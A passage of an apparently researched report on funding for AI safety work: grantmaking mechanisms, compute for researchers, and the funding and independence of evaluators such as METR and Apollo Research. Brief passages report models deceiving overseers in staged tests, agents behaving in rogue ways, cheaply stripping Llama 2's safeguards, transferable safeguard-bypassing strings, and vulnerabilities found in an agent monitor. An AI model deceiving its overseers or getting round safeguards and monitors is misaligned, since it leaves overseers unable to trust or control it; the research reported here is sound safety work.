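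A Speculation Grant counts towards whatever amount is later recommended in the main round, and SFF then repays the Speculator's budget. In 2025, Speculators had already given seven grantees a total of about $590,000 more than the evaluators later recommended. The Center for AI Safety, for example, had received $433,911, but its final recommendation was $289,000. The $590,000 excludes grantees who received a Speculation Grant but no recommendation, so it understates the disagreement between Speculators and evaluators.

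### Lightcone Commons

Habryka launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026 as a faster and more open version of the S-process. SFF's 2025 round had one funder, Tallinn, and its 2026 main round had two. Lightcone Commons accepts any trusted donor who might give at least $50,000 in a round. Donors can follow the platform's evaluators, bring their own evaluators or choose grantees themselves. They see the applications before promising any money.

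Donors who like the same project share its cost in proportion to their budgets. For example, one of two donors with equal budgets might want a project to receive up to $100,000, and the other up to $150,000. They each pay half of the first $100,000, and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000.

Habryka also removed some of the work that had worn out SFF's evaluators. Evaluators may ignore applications outside their own subject, and applicants don't need a Speculation Grant to be considered. The application form has only four required sections. Some donors give chosen individuals a budget for immediate grants, and if the next round funds the same project, it repays the grant.

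Applications for the first round closed on 23 August, and evaluators were due to make recommendations about two months later. By 1 November Lightcone Commons had published no results, though at least one grantee, the forecasting site Manifold Markets, had announced a grant of $275,000. The platform expected to distribute about $45 million, up from an original estimate of $15 million to $25 million. It now aims to hold a round every month, which Habryka has said could cut the average decision time to two or three weeks, but the platform hasn't yet shown that it can keep to that schedule.

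Donors pay a 5 percent fee on top of their grants, 3 percent for the platform and 2 percent for the evaluators whose advice they follow. If donors followed evaluators' advice on all $45 million and paid the full 2 percent, the 15 evaluators would share $900,000, an average of $60,000 each. That is enough to pay for serious work, which SFF's nominal 30 hours do not allow. The fee also gives evaluators a reason to recommend grants that donors already favor. Habryka also has a conflict of interest, because he runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that raises money from some of the same people. SFF recommended $1.3 million for it in 2025.

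### Regranting at Manifund

Regranting means giving an individual a budget and letting them make grants from it without a committee's approval. At Manifund, donors contribute to the whole programme or to a regrantor they trust. The regrantor finds a project, sometimes among the proposals posted on Manifund's website, and decides how much to give. Manifund handles the legal work and the payment, and publishes the grant. Regrantors who choose well may get more money.

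Thirteen Manifund regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025. For 2026, Manifund hoped to raise $5 million, enough to give 15 experienced regrantors $200,000 each and 20 others $50,000 each, with $1 million left over. It asks donors to add 5 percent to cover its costs.

Manifund argues that "many people's first $100k of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100k." Almost everyone who works in the field knows of one or two promising people whom no foundation has noticed, and the cheapest way to use this knowledge is to give the person who has it a budget for grants. In October 2023, for example, the regrantor Joel Becker paid Rob Long $7,200 for five weeks of work on AI consciousness. The smallest grant Manifund reports for Coefficient is larger, at $12,000. Long would otherwise have spent the five weeks applying for jobs. He later founded Eleos AI, a research group that has raised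 more than $2 million.

Manifund's favourite case is Timaeus, a group that studies how abilities develop inside AI models during training. Four regrantors gave it $143,000 in August 2023, its first funding. Timaeus grew and eventually merged with Resolution, which then received $160 million from Coefficient. Manifund calculates that if its early grant had been a stake in a start-up, it would have grown 53-fold, to $7.6 million. That is more than the $5.2 million the regranting programme has cost since it began.

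The calculation shows that the four regrantors spotted something the largest funder later valued highly, but not that Timaeus has made AI any safer. A later grant pays for future work, whereas a share price reflects what investors think a company is worth, and Coefficient could be wrong about Resolution. Manifund also picked Timaeus from three years of grants for a fundraising appeal, and it leads the list because it became part of a $160 million organisation. Still, a funder that makes many bets as small as this $143,000 one can afford to lose most of them.

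### The academic call at Schmidt Sciences

In an academic call for proposals, the funder publishes the research questions it cares about, with a deadline and a maximum award. Researchers write proposals, specialists judge them, and the funder chooses among those that score well. The money usually goes to the researcher's university.

Schmidt Sciences chose 27 projects in the first round of its AI safety programme, according to its *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025). The projects were to develop better ways to test large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Winners also got computing power from the Center for AI Safety and access to OpenAI's models. They included Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern AI who warns that AI could be catastrophic, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*. A regrantor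 who relied on friends in AI safety might well have missed Narayanan.

In 2026 Schmidt Sciences ran three more calls, on trustworthy AI, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and the behaviour of many AI systems acting together. The third, run jointly with Google DeepMind and others, offered up to $300,000 for smaller projects and up to $1 million for larger ones. The first two closed in May, and Schmidt Sciences promised decisions in the summer. Manifund found no announcement of winners by 1 November, although applicants may have heard privately. The programme's leader, Michael Belinsky, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July, which may have slowed decisions.

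### Speed, cost and kinds of error

The average grants in this table come from Coefficient's main AI fund in 2025, SFF's main round in 2026, all Manifund projects in 2026 up to 1 November, and Schmidt's first 27 awards. The last row divides each funder's expected AI safety giving in 2026 by Manifund's estimate of how many staff the funder has.

| | Coefficient Giving | SFF | Manifund | Schmidt Sciences |
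|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | 12 days in one case; up to 3 months for open calls | about 5 months from deadline | days | over 5 months in 2026 |
| Average grant | $1.7 million | $549,000 | $42,000 | $370,000 |
| Who can apply | a few open calls; staff find most grantees | charities, companies, and individuals with a sponsor | anyone | mainly academics, during a call |
| Giving per staff member | $13 million | $6 million | $4 million | $10 million |

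The last row makes every funder except Coefficient look cheaper to run than it is, because the row leaves out SFF's evaluators and Speculators, Manifund's regrantors and any outside experts who review proposals for Schmidt. Coefficient's figure is high mainly because its grants are so large, and checking a $70 million budget doesn't take 40 times as long as checking a $1.7 million one.

Manifund is the most open, because anyone can read both the proposals and the grants on its website. SFF publishes how much each track recommended, but two of its 2026 evaluators are anonymous. Coefficient publishes many of its grants but not the competing proposals it turned down.

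When Coefficient misjudges something, it does so on a large scale. Its staff share information and apply the same funding standard, so if one of them undervalues a project, a colleague may not give it a second chance. Coefficient was slow to increase its funding for technical safety research, which affected the entire field. Mowshowitz worries that new donors will give their money to large, cautious grantmaking organisations that all make similar mistakes.

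The S-process has the opposite weakness. One enthusiast can fund a project that eleven colleagues think is useless or even harmful. That risk is acceptable when the worst outcome is wasted money, but some work on AI could make things worse, for instance by speeding up the technology it is meant to control. In 2026 SFF asked nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants, but the opinions were not binding. Lightcone Commons gives evaluators no way to block a grant.

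Regrantors fund people they have come across, so someone with a good idea but no connections may miss out, and regrantors can mistake friendship for merit. The losses from their bad grants are small. Expert reviewers are better able to catch a technical mistake, but they tend to prefer established researchers and methods. Expert review can also be too slow for AI, where a proposal to study a particular model may be out of date by the time the money arrives.

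### Is the field short of grantmakers?

In May 2026 Muehlhauser argued that AI safety had plenty of money coming but far too few people who could judge where it should go. Dozens of philanthropists hoped to give the field tens of billions of dollars within several years. A new grantmaker on Coefficient's AI teams would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and quite possibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient hired one fewer person, he wrote, that money would usually go unspent for another year.

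He was recruiting at the time, so he had a reason to make the jobs sound important. But Coefficient had often hired fewer people than planned in its hiring rounds, and it had just extended its deadline because too few people had applied. It had also closed a public call for proposals to give its staff more time to create new organisations.

The most forceful objection came from a part-time evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) whom Muehlhauser called Scott. This was evidently the blogger Scott Alexander, since *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists him among that year's evaluators. He could immediately name five organisations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. SFF's temporary evaluators spent a month or two on their work and directed millions of dollars to groups like these using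 common sense. He argued that Coefficient should be able to do the same if this was easy, and that SFF was doing harm and should stop if it was hard.

Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation could have a funding gap for several reasons. It might want less of its budget to come from Coefficient. Its plans for more money might be worthwhile but fall below Coefficient's bar. Coefficient might have funded it recently and lack the time to reassess it every few months, or might not have reached it in the queue yet. He also had private information that made him doubt some of SFF's choices, and he wondered whether evaluators with more time would have chosen differently.

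His main answer was that most of the new staff time would go into working out what the field lacked and finding someone to build it. This takes far more time per dollar than responding to applications, which is nearly all that SFF's evaluators do. He denied wanting only experienced people and said several successful members of his team had joined during or straight after their studies. Another commenter pointed out that those members had all been to Harvard or Oxford, which suggests that Coefficient may have few candidates partly because of where it looks.

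SFF's figures weaken Alexander's example. In 2025 it recommended $1.13 million for Palisade, $783,000 for Tarbell, $548,000 for METR and $289,000 for MATS, a total of $2.75 million. Even in the simulation with $15 million more to spend, METR's total would have been only $1.76 million. The evaluators' record therefore offers little guidance on grants of $10 million, though it doesn't prove that METR would have wasted that much, since the evaluators were working within a budget. Most of the five had also already received money from Coefficient.

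Alexander's argument is stronger for smaller sums. Mowshowitz says he would happily have seen his 2026 choices receive "vastly more money" than the round had available. So at least one SFF evaluator had too little money for the projects he favoured, while Coefficient had money but lacked time. Moskovitz's $29 million for the SFF round partly addressed this mismatch, whatever his reasons for giving it.

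Coefficient's procedures also contributed to its shortage. Its staff simplified the process in the spring of 2026, and by August its commitments had surged. In September it still said that staff time was its main constraint and that it was hiring aggressively, but by mid-October its careers page listed no vacancies. Muehlhauser had said in May that Coefficient can take on only so many beginners before it needs more experienced managers to supervise them, which may explain the lack of openings.

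Muehlhauser's case is strongest for the slow work of starting new organisations. Part-time grantmakers can do some of it, as the four regrantors did when they gave Timaeus its first $143,000. But Timaeus already had founders, and Muehlhauser wants to hire people who will look for founders.

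## Who gives safety researchers computing power, and on what terms?

A grant for salaries is of limited use to a researcher who lacks the computing power to run experiments. Universities and small nonprofits own few of the graphics processors (GPUs) that modern AI models run on, and renting them is expensive. Philanthropists pay for some of this computing power, often as part of ordinary grants, and technology companies donate some. The largest public promise so far, from NVIDIA, covers only research in Britain.

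### What the experiments need

Researchers can run the simplest safety tests without their own GPUs. They send questions to a model through its API, the connection a company provides for other people's software, and pay for each token (a word or part of one) that goes in or comes out. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, a test with 1,000 questions and 2,000 tokens per question would cost $20.

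Testing AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, costs much more because an agent may read and write millions of tokens per task. At the same price, 100 tasks of 5 million tokens each would cost $5,000. Running every task five times, to see how often the agent succeeds, would cost $25,000.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further to change how it behaves. Researchers usually do it on GPUs, with a model whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) are public. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. The A100, an NVIDIA chip common in academic work, holds 80 gigabytes, so loading the model takes two. Adjusting every weight with standard methods takes roughly 16 bytes per weight, or 14 A100s, before counting the training data.

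Cheaper methods adjust only a small set of added weights. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) lists a project in which Pranav Gade and three colleagues used a few hundred dollars of compute to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2. The model then refused fewer than 1 percent of harmful requests.

Studying a model's internals also requires GPUs, because an API normally returns only the model's answer and not the calculations behind it. Recording those calculations takes a lot of storage, since one layer of a 70-billion-weight model can produce about 16 kilobytes of data per token, or 16 terabytes over a billion tokens.

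Researchers can sometimes find weaknesses in closed models by studying open ones. Andy Zou and colleagues, who also used CAIS's machines, searched for strings of text that would bypass open models' safeguards. Some of those strings also worked on GPT-4, whose weights the researchers could not see.

### Cash, clusters and credits

Cash is the most flexible support. In May 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $2,587,634 over three years for Jacob Steinhardt's lab at Berkeley to buy compute, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research*. The lab can look for the best price and change supplier if a better chip comes out, but buying compute takes time and some expertise.

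With a shared cluster, one organisation runs the machines and many researchers use them. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,443,540 over three years for Hofvarpnir Studios to build and maintain a cluster for Steinhardt's lab, with access for the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Sharing makes sense because a single researcher's demand is uneven. She may need 16 GPUs for a week and then none while she interprets the results.

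Cloud credits are prepaid use of a single company's data centres, where researchers can run any open models they like. API credits are more restrictive because they pay only for answers from the supplier's own models. They work well for testing a model but don't let researchers look inside it.

### The Center for AI Safety's cluster

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) runs the best-known shared cluster in the field, and researchers use it for free. The cluster has 256 A100 GPUs in 32 servers of eight, which CAIS rents from Oracle's cloud business, according to its *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation*. It cost $2.8 million in 2023, according to Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a summary of the charity's tax filing.

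Much of that money probably came from Moskovitz and Tuna. Open Philanthropy recommended $5.16 million in November 2022, according to its *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*, and $4.03 million five months later, according to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)*. In October 2023 Open Philanthropy added a final $1.87 million, which it called an "exit grant" covering about a year of operations. The three grants total $11.05 million, all for general support, so nobody outside CAIS can say how much of it was spent on GPUs.

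Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a list compiled from tax filings, shows other donors to the center. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a large sponsor of donor-advised funds, gave $2.5 million in 2023 and 2024. The list doesn't name whoever recommended those gifts. OpenAI's nonprofit gave $333,333 in 2024.

#### Who can use it

CAIS approves projects one at a time. The lead researcher can add up to four collaborators, and more with permission. Access lasts until one of three review points a year, which CAIS schedules after the main AI conference deadlines. A team that sends no progress report loses access. Students on training programmes and other early-career researchers can generally use only part of the cluster.

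The Center for AI Safety does not provide computing power for work that makes AI models more capable in general, or that makes them safer only by making them more capable. For example, a model that reasons better might give fewer dangerous wrong answers, but a project to improve its reasoning would not qualify. The rule keeps a safety charity from paying for research that AI companies have strong reasons to fund themselves.

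Approved teams have no cap on GPUs or hours, but they have to queue. A widely used program called SLURM orders jobs based on how long each has waited, how many GPUs it needs and how much its group has used lately. If two groups submit identical jobs at the same time, the group that has used less will normally go first. Asking for eight GPUs when two would do pushes a group's later jobs down the queue.

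Large jobs get lower priority, and none can run for more than 48 hours without permission from staff. Each user has 500 gigabytes of storage by default, enough to hold the recordings described above for only about 30 million tokens. These rules favour many medium-sized experiments over a few big ones. They do little to ease the shortage of GPUs in the weeks before a conference deadline, when demand is highest and CAIS warns that reserving them may be impossible.

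#### What came out of it

In 2023 the cluster served over 200 researchers on 63 projects, with 36 papers published or under review. Each project received about $44,000 of compute on average. When CAIS surveyed users, 70 percent said their project would have been impossible at its current scope without the cluster, and the other 30 percent said it had sped them up considerably. Users got the compute for free, so they probably overstated its benefits a little, but few could have found $44,000 of compute elsewhere.

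By the end of 2024, the cluster had supported about 350 researchers and 109 papers with more than 4,000 citations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024). These counts don't show whether the research made any AI system safer.

#### Closed to most newcomers

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) now accepts new outside applications to use its computing cluster only from researchers with a Schmidt Sciences grant for AI safety. It gives no reason, but money may be part of it. The exit grant was only two-thirds of what the cluster alone had cost in 2023, and CAIS had other work to pay for.

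Other newcomers have to find compute elsewhere. Schmidt Sciences itself argues that university researchers lack the resources to contribute effectively. It is now recruiting a specialist in GPU computing, according to Manifund, so it may be planning to arrange more compute.

### What 256 GPUs provide

If 256 GPUs ran every hour of the year, they would provide about 2.24 million GPU-hours. CAIS served roughly 200 researchers in 2023, and an equal split among that many would give each about 11,200 hours, enough to run one GPU all year and a second for more than three months. Real use would be lower because machines break down and sit idle between jobs.

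CAIS's $2.8 million in costs works out at about $1.25 per GPU-hour, including support staff, if all the GPUs ran throughout 2023. A small team that rents by the hour has less bargaining power than the tenant of a whole cluster, and the Foresight Institute, which funds work on AI and other technologies, warns that rental prices are rising. The example below therefore assumes $2 per GPU-hour, which is a round number for a rented A100 rather than a quoted price. The total changes in proportion to this rate.

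Take a project that fine-tunes an open model in 12 different ways to see which of them make it more deceptive.

| Step | GPUs × hours × runs | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Getting the code to work | 2 × 12 × 5 | 120 | $240 |
| Fine-tuning | 8 × 10 × 12 | 960 | $1,920 |
| Testing each version | 2 × 5 × 12 | 120 | $240 |
| **Total** | | **1,200** | **$2,400** |

The project would use about a tenth of one researcher's equal share of CAIS's cluster for a year. If the first results were confusing and the team had to repeat everything, it would cost $4,800. Newer chips can easily cost $4 an hour, and at that price it would cost $9,600, although a faster chip would take fewer hours.

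By comparison, the Berkeley grant averages about $863,000 a year. That would pay for 79 A100s around the clock at $1.25 an hour each, so a single well-funded lab can afford nearly a third as much compute as CAIS's cluster.

### Small grants from BlueDot

BlueDot Impact, the training organisation, pays for compute on the smallest scale. Its first 77 rapid grants totalled just over $50,000, an average of about $650. Most of them covered compute and API credits for people testing models, training small ones or repeating published research. At $2 an hour, $650 buys 325 GPU-hours, a little over a quarter of the project above.

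Most of these grants went to people who had taken or helped teach BlueDot's courses. BlueDot Impact looks for work that is already under way but held up by a specific cost, such as compute. It later raised the maximum to $10,000, and then to $20,000, according to Manifund. The application takes about 15 minutes and the decision five days on average. A $20,000 grant would cover the project above eight times over, so the cost of GPUs no longer seems a good reason for a beginner with a modest idea to give up.

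### Foresight's case for owning the machines

The Foresight Institute thinks researchers should depend less on rented compute. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP* asked for clusters that an ordinary person could set up at home, software to run them, and plans for selling them widely. By the institute's figures, five companies hold 71 percent of the world's AI compute. The institute argues that people who rent from such companies risk exposing their data, paying steeply higher prices, or losing access if the supplier or a government decides to use the machines for something else.

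Whether owning a server is cheaper than renting depends mostly on how much the owner uses it. Suppose a server costs $12,000 per GPU, and renting a similar GPU costs $2 an hour. Leaving aside electricity and repairs, the owner breaks even after 6,000 hours of use. That takes about 16 months if the server runs half the time, but almost seven years if it runs a tenth of the time, and by then the chips will be badly out of date.

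Foresight partly anticipated this in its call, suggesting that owners could sell idle time on their machines or connect them to larger community clusters. Both ideas weaken the security case a little, because strangers' jobs would run on the researcher's machine. Foresight also concedes that open compute "can be dangerous in some ways", though it thinks centralisation has risks too. For a team studying stolen weights or working malware, keeping the work off other people's servers may be worth the extra cost. For most others, a typical Foresight grant would probably go further on rented GPUs.

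### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models and studies how to control them, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund alignment research. The project began with more than £15 million and offered grants of up to £1 million, alongside up to £5 million of cloud credits from Amazon Web Services, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

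By February 2026 the fund had grown to over £27 million and had chosen its first 60 projects, in eight countries. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that OpenAI had promised £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. If those 60 projects shared all the AWS credits equally, each would get about £83,000 worth. The theorists would presumably need much less, and an equal split would leave nothing for later rounds.

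The UK AI Security Institute lists an unusually mixed set of backers:

- **Public bodies:** the British institute itself, its Canadian and Australian counterparts, and two British research funders, UK Research and Innovation and ARIA.
- **Companies:** OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS and Anthropic.
- **Philanthropies and investors:** Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy.

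The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a research charity, is also a backer. Few of these contributions are public. OpenAI's money and the maximum value of the AWS credits add up to £10.6 million. That would be 39 percent of the £27 million total, but the government has not made clear whether the total includes the credits.

An arrangement like this helps researchers because one application can lead to both a salary and computing power, and the institute's scientists run the programme rather than the companies. A company that gives credits directly would have to find and judge the researchers itself, or give the credits to whoever asks first.

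### NVIDIA's $250 million

In October 2026, NVIDIA made a much larger pledge of compute, which it values at $50 million a year for five years. That annual figure is more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in all of 2025. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* links the pledge to growing scrutiny after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed rogue behaviour by their own agents.

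At $2 an hour, $50 million would buy 25 million GPU-hours a year. That is about 2,850 A100s running continuously, or 11 times the size of CAIS's cluster. At $4 an hour, it would buy half that. NVIDIA has not published the price it used, the type of chip or the number of hours, so nobody can yet work out what researchers will receive.

NVIDIA will pay for access through British cloud companies that use its chips, but it has yet to choose those companies or agree terms with them. Most of the compute should go to the wider British research community, and the rest to the Oxford-led BOLD lab, the SOFAIR lab led by University College London, and Imperial College London. NVIDIA has not explained how other researchers will apply.

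Some of the work may also count as safety research only in a broad sense. SOFAIR is exploring new designs for open-source AI and easier ways to build and use it. BOLD is developing ways for AI systems to learn and adapt. Parts of this work could make agents safer, and BOLD's director says his lab wants to build in human oversight from the start. But CAIS's rule against general capabilities work would probably have excluded some of this work. NVIDIA reserves the compute for safety and security research but doesn't say who will decide what qualifies.

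NVIDIA has an obvious commercial interest in the gift. Its cloud partners get paying business, researchers learn to work on its hardware, and some of them will use its security software for agents. But $50 million a year of compute could also support experiments that no British university could otherwise afford.

### Donors' money and companies' gifts

Putting the main sources side by side shows how far the published sums for compute now lean towards companies.

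| Support | Who provides it | Published size |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for Steinhardt's lab | philanthropic donors, in cash | $2.6 million over 3 years |
| Hofvarpnir's cluster | philanthropic donors, in cash | $1.4 million over 3 years |
| CAIS's cluster | mostly philanthropic donors | $2.8 million in 2023 |
| BlueDot's first 77 rapid grants | philanthropic donors, in cash | just over $50,000 |
| API access for Schmidt's grantees | OpenAI, in kind | not published |
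| Credits for the Alignment Project | AWS, in kind | up to £5 million |
| Compute for British research | NVIDIA, in kind | "valued at" $250 million over 5 years |

The table understates what philanthropists spend on compute. Redwood Research and Epoch AI, for example, can use part of their large grants from Coefficient Giving to buy it. Donors' biggest contribution to compute probably comes through general support, and no public record shows how much of that support goes to compute.

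Mercor, which supplies AI developers with training data, doesn't fit neatly into either group. In September 2026 it committed $5 million to safety research, covering API costs, researchers' hours and time from the experts on its platform. Recipients must be institutions in the US or Britain.

Company fellowships combine compute with other support. Anthropic's programme, for example, pays outside researchers a stipend for several months, covers their compute and gives them mentors from its staff. This combination helps researchers early in their careers, but the compute ends with the fellowship, so a fellow who wants to continue the project independently has to find another source.

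### What a gift in kind is worth

Companies tend to value credits at list price, but the recipient might have paid much less for the same computing power. If a lab could rent the same GPUs elsewhere for half the supplier's price, $100,000 of credits is worth at most $50,000 to it. The gift may cost the supplier even less, particularly if the machines would otherwise sit idle. Adding credits at list price to cash grants in a total for the field therefore exaggerates what companies give.

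Credits also usually expire. A team that has to spend them within a year may run its largest experiments before it has worked out the small ones, or use a large model where a smaller one would have done. A team can hold cash until it is ready to spend it. Philanthropic compute isn't guaranteed either, as CAIS's exit grant shows, so a multi-year promise from NVIDIA may be steadier than a cluster that depends on annual donations.

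A supplier can change its prices, close an account or retire a model. Researchers who relied on a retired model may be unable to repeat their results. Moving from one cloud to another means copying data and rewriting software, and this work grows the longer a team stays. When researchers use API credits, the company whose model they are studying can see their questions and may prohibit some kinds of test.

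A researcher with $1 million in ordinary API credits can test only the models a company offers its customers, and even a free data centre would not give her the weights of a private model. Companies decide separately which outside testers can use a model before release. Work on open models can partly make up for this lack of access, as the attack on GPT-4 did, but a result from a weaker open model may not hold for the most capable private ones.

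### Compute or people?

No study has directly compared how much safety research an extra GPU and an extra researcher would produce. CAIS's survey comes closest, but it covered only people who had applied for GPUs. People who had struggled to hire would presumably have answered differently.

BlueDot Impact offers some evidence that grants for things other than compute can also have a high impact. Most of its early rapid grants paid for compute, but it counts several that did not among its highest-impact grants, and it widened the programme to include events and help for promising people. This is BlueDot's judgement of its own grants, and its training business benefits from a focus on talent. Foresight, by contrast, asks applicants to put money into compute and automation "instead of large team budgets", on the theory that AI can now do more of the work.

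Costs give a better idea of where compute becomes the main constraint. At $2 per GPU-hour, one researcher's equal share of CAIS's cluster, about 11,200 GPU-hours a year, is worth about $22,400. That is well below a researcher's salary, so it would make little sense for a funder to hire someone and refuse to pay for that much compute. Running one eight-GPU server all year costs about $140,000, roughly as much as another researcher might, so beyond that point a team has to choose between more compute and more staff.

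Theorists and people who run small API tests will seldom reach that point, but teams that train many versions of a large model or test agents on long tasks can pass it within months. For those teams, NVIDIA's compute could be worth nearly as much as cash if they work in Britain and already have the staff to use it.

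## Who pays for safety testing, and how independent are the testers?

Donors provide most of the money for independent safety tests, also called evaluations, but AI companies decide who sees their private models and often have a say in what the testers publish. A researcher with enough money can rent as many GPUs as she needs, but only OpenAI can give her access to a model it hasn't released.

### What an evaluation costs

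A team that wants to measure how well AI agents can break into computer systems has to design tasks that a program can mark automatically, then pay skilled people to attempt the same tasks. Their results form a human baseline, which shows how hard the tasks are. The nonprofit tester METR uses such baselines in its best-known measurement, which rates agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long those tasks take people.

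The prices below are illustrative and assume that each model attempt uses 5 million tokens at $10 per million, as in the earlier example of testing agents.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---:|
| Designing the tasks | 50 tasks × 3 days × $800 a day | $120,000 |
| Human baseline | 50 tasks × 3 people × 8 hours × $100 an hour | $120,000 |
| Running the models | 50 tasks × 5 attempts × 4 models × $50 | $50,000 |
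| Researchers | 2 people × half a year × $200,000 a year | $200,000 |
| **Total** | | **$490,000** |

The human baseline gets much more expensive as agents improve, because the team needs longer tasks to challenge them. If each task took a person 40 hours instead of eight, the baseline would cost $600,000 and the whole project $970,000.

Salaries are the other large cost. METR's founder, Barnes, writes in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that hiring is the organization's main constraint. Testers have to judge a company's arguments about the safety of its model, and these depend on details of how the company trained it. People who can follow these arguments could usually work for the company instead, at a salary few charities can match.

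### Grants for new tests

In November 2023 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, to measure how well AI agents do consequential real-world work. It offered grants of roughly $300,000 to $3 million. One benchmark it funded was Cybench, a set of 40 tasks that Stanford researchers took from hacking competitions. They got a human baseline at almost no cost by using the fastest competing team's time on each task. Government institutes and AI companies adopted Cybench, but by 2026 the strongest models could solve nearly all of its tasks. Funders may therefore have to pay for a harder benchmark within two or three years of funding one.

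FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, shows how a test can lose credibility when the tested company pays for it. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and answers. Epoch disclosed this only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a strong score, and later admitted that it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. Nobody has shown that OpenAI misused its access, but outsiders had less reason to trust the score. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $70,000 from Coefficient Giving for FrontierMath in March 2025 and $600,000 for compute in July 2026.

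The 27 projects in Schmidt Sciences' $10 million programme also aim to produce better tests. Daniel Kang of the University of Illinois is measuring whether AI agents can carry out complex cyberattacks (Adams, 2025, *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*). His colleague Bo Li is building a virtual environment for testing agents and will use it to study how much access to a model each kind of evaluation requires. Her results could give testers evidence to support their requests for more access, which companies can otherwise easily dismiss.

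Schmidt Sciences also chose Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University researcher who sits on OpenAI's board and chairs its safety committee. That role gives him good reason to want reliable tests, but a test that embarrassed OpenAI would put him in an awkward position. OpenAI also gives the programme's researchers free use of its models.

### The AI Safety Fund

AI companies and donors have also paid for tests together. The AI Safety Fund started in late 2023 with just over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard and McGovern foundations also contributed. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, that shared more than $5 million, an average of more than $450,000 each. One recipient, SecureBio,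 is testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm.

At first a separate nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund, which gave the researchers some independence from the companies whose products they were testing. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum, the companies' own association, took over. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks. Manifund found no new grants in 2026 and thinks the fund is winding down. The fund raised $10 million, a modest sum for four of the richest companies in AI and several philanthropists.

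### METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI

METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center and became independent in 2023. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced the grant of about $38 million for a joint project with RAND, of which roughly $17 million went to METR. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported about $71 million of new commitments in six months.

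METR's named supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Astralis Foundation, the UK AI Security Institute and people at the trading firm Jane Street. Coefficient Giving isn't among them, though the list is incomplete. METR also earns a little from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

METR takes no money from AI companies, including for its risk assessments. It used to accept gifts from their employees if the donors weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. METR does accept free use of the companies' models, which Barnes acknowledged is a conflicting incentive.

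In 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023, specialises in studying scheming, where an AI system pursues its own aims while hiding them from the people in charge. In December 2024 it reported that several leading models sometimes deceived their overseers in staged tests. It has since worked with OpenAI on training that reduces this behaviour.

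Apollo Research asks the companies it tests to pay a fair market rate. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that Apollo wants testing to develop like larger, established industries, in which evaluators charge for their work. Apollo refuses any fee that depends on the result, and it keeps staff off tests of companies in which they have a financial interest. It also turns down other grants and investments from organisations it tests or expects to test.

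Apollo was nevertheless one of 11 groups to receive a grant from the AI Safety Fund, for work on monitors that detect scheming. Some of the fund's money came from companies whose models Apollo evaluates. The grant may have come before Apollo published its rules, and a pooled fund makes Apollo less dependent on any one company, but someone who reads the rules strictly could still object. Apollo also has donors outside the industry, including the GTR AI Safety Fund.

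FAR.AI, a nonprofit founded in 2022, does more general research than METR or Apollo. It is best known for showing that AI systems can be far better than humans at a task and still have serious weaknesses that an attacker can exploit. It also tests models by trying to make them misbehave, and runs workshops for researchers from companies, universities and governments. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 in a year.

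FAR.AI's five main supporters, which it presents as a sign of independence, share some of the same funders. They are Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), the think tank CSET and the AI Safety Fund. CSET depends mainly on Coefficient. Tallinn was SFF's only funder in 2025, and he and Schmidt Sciences both gave to the AI Safety Fund. Most of the $30 million therefore probably comes from three fortunes, and AI companies also contributed through the AI Safety Fund. The announcement gives no rule on accepting payment or credits from companies that FAR.AI tests.

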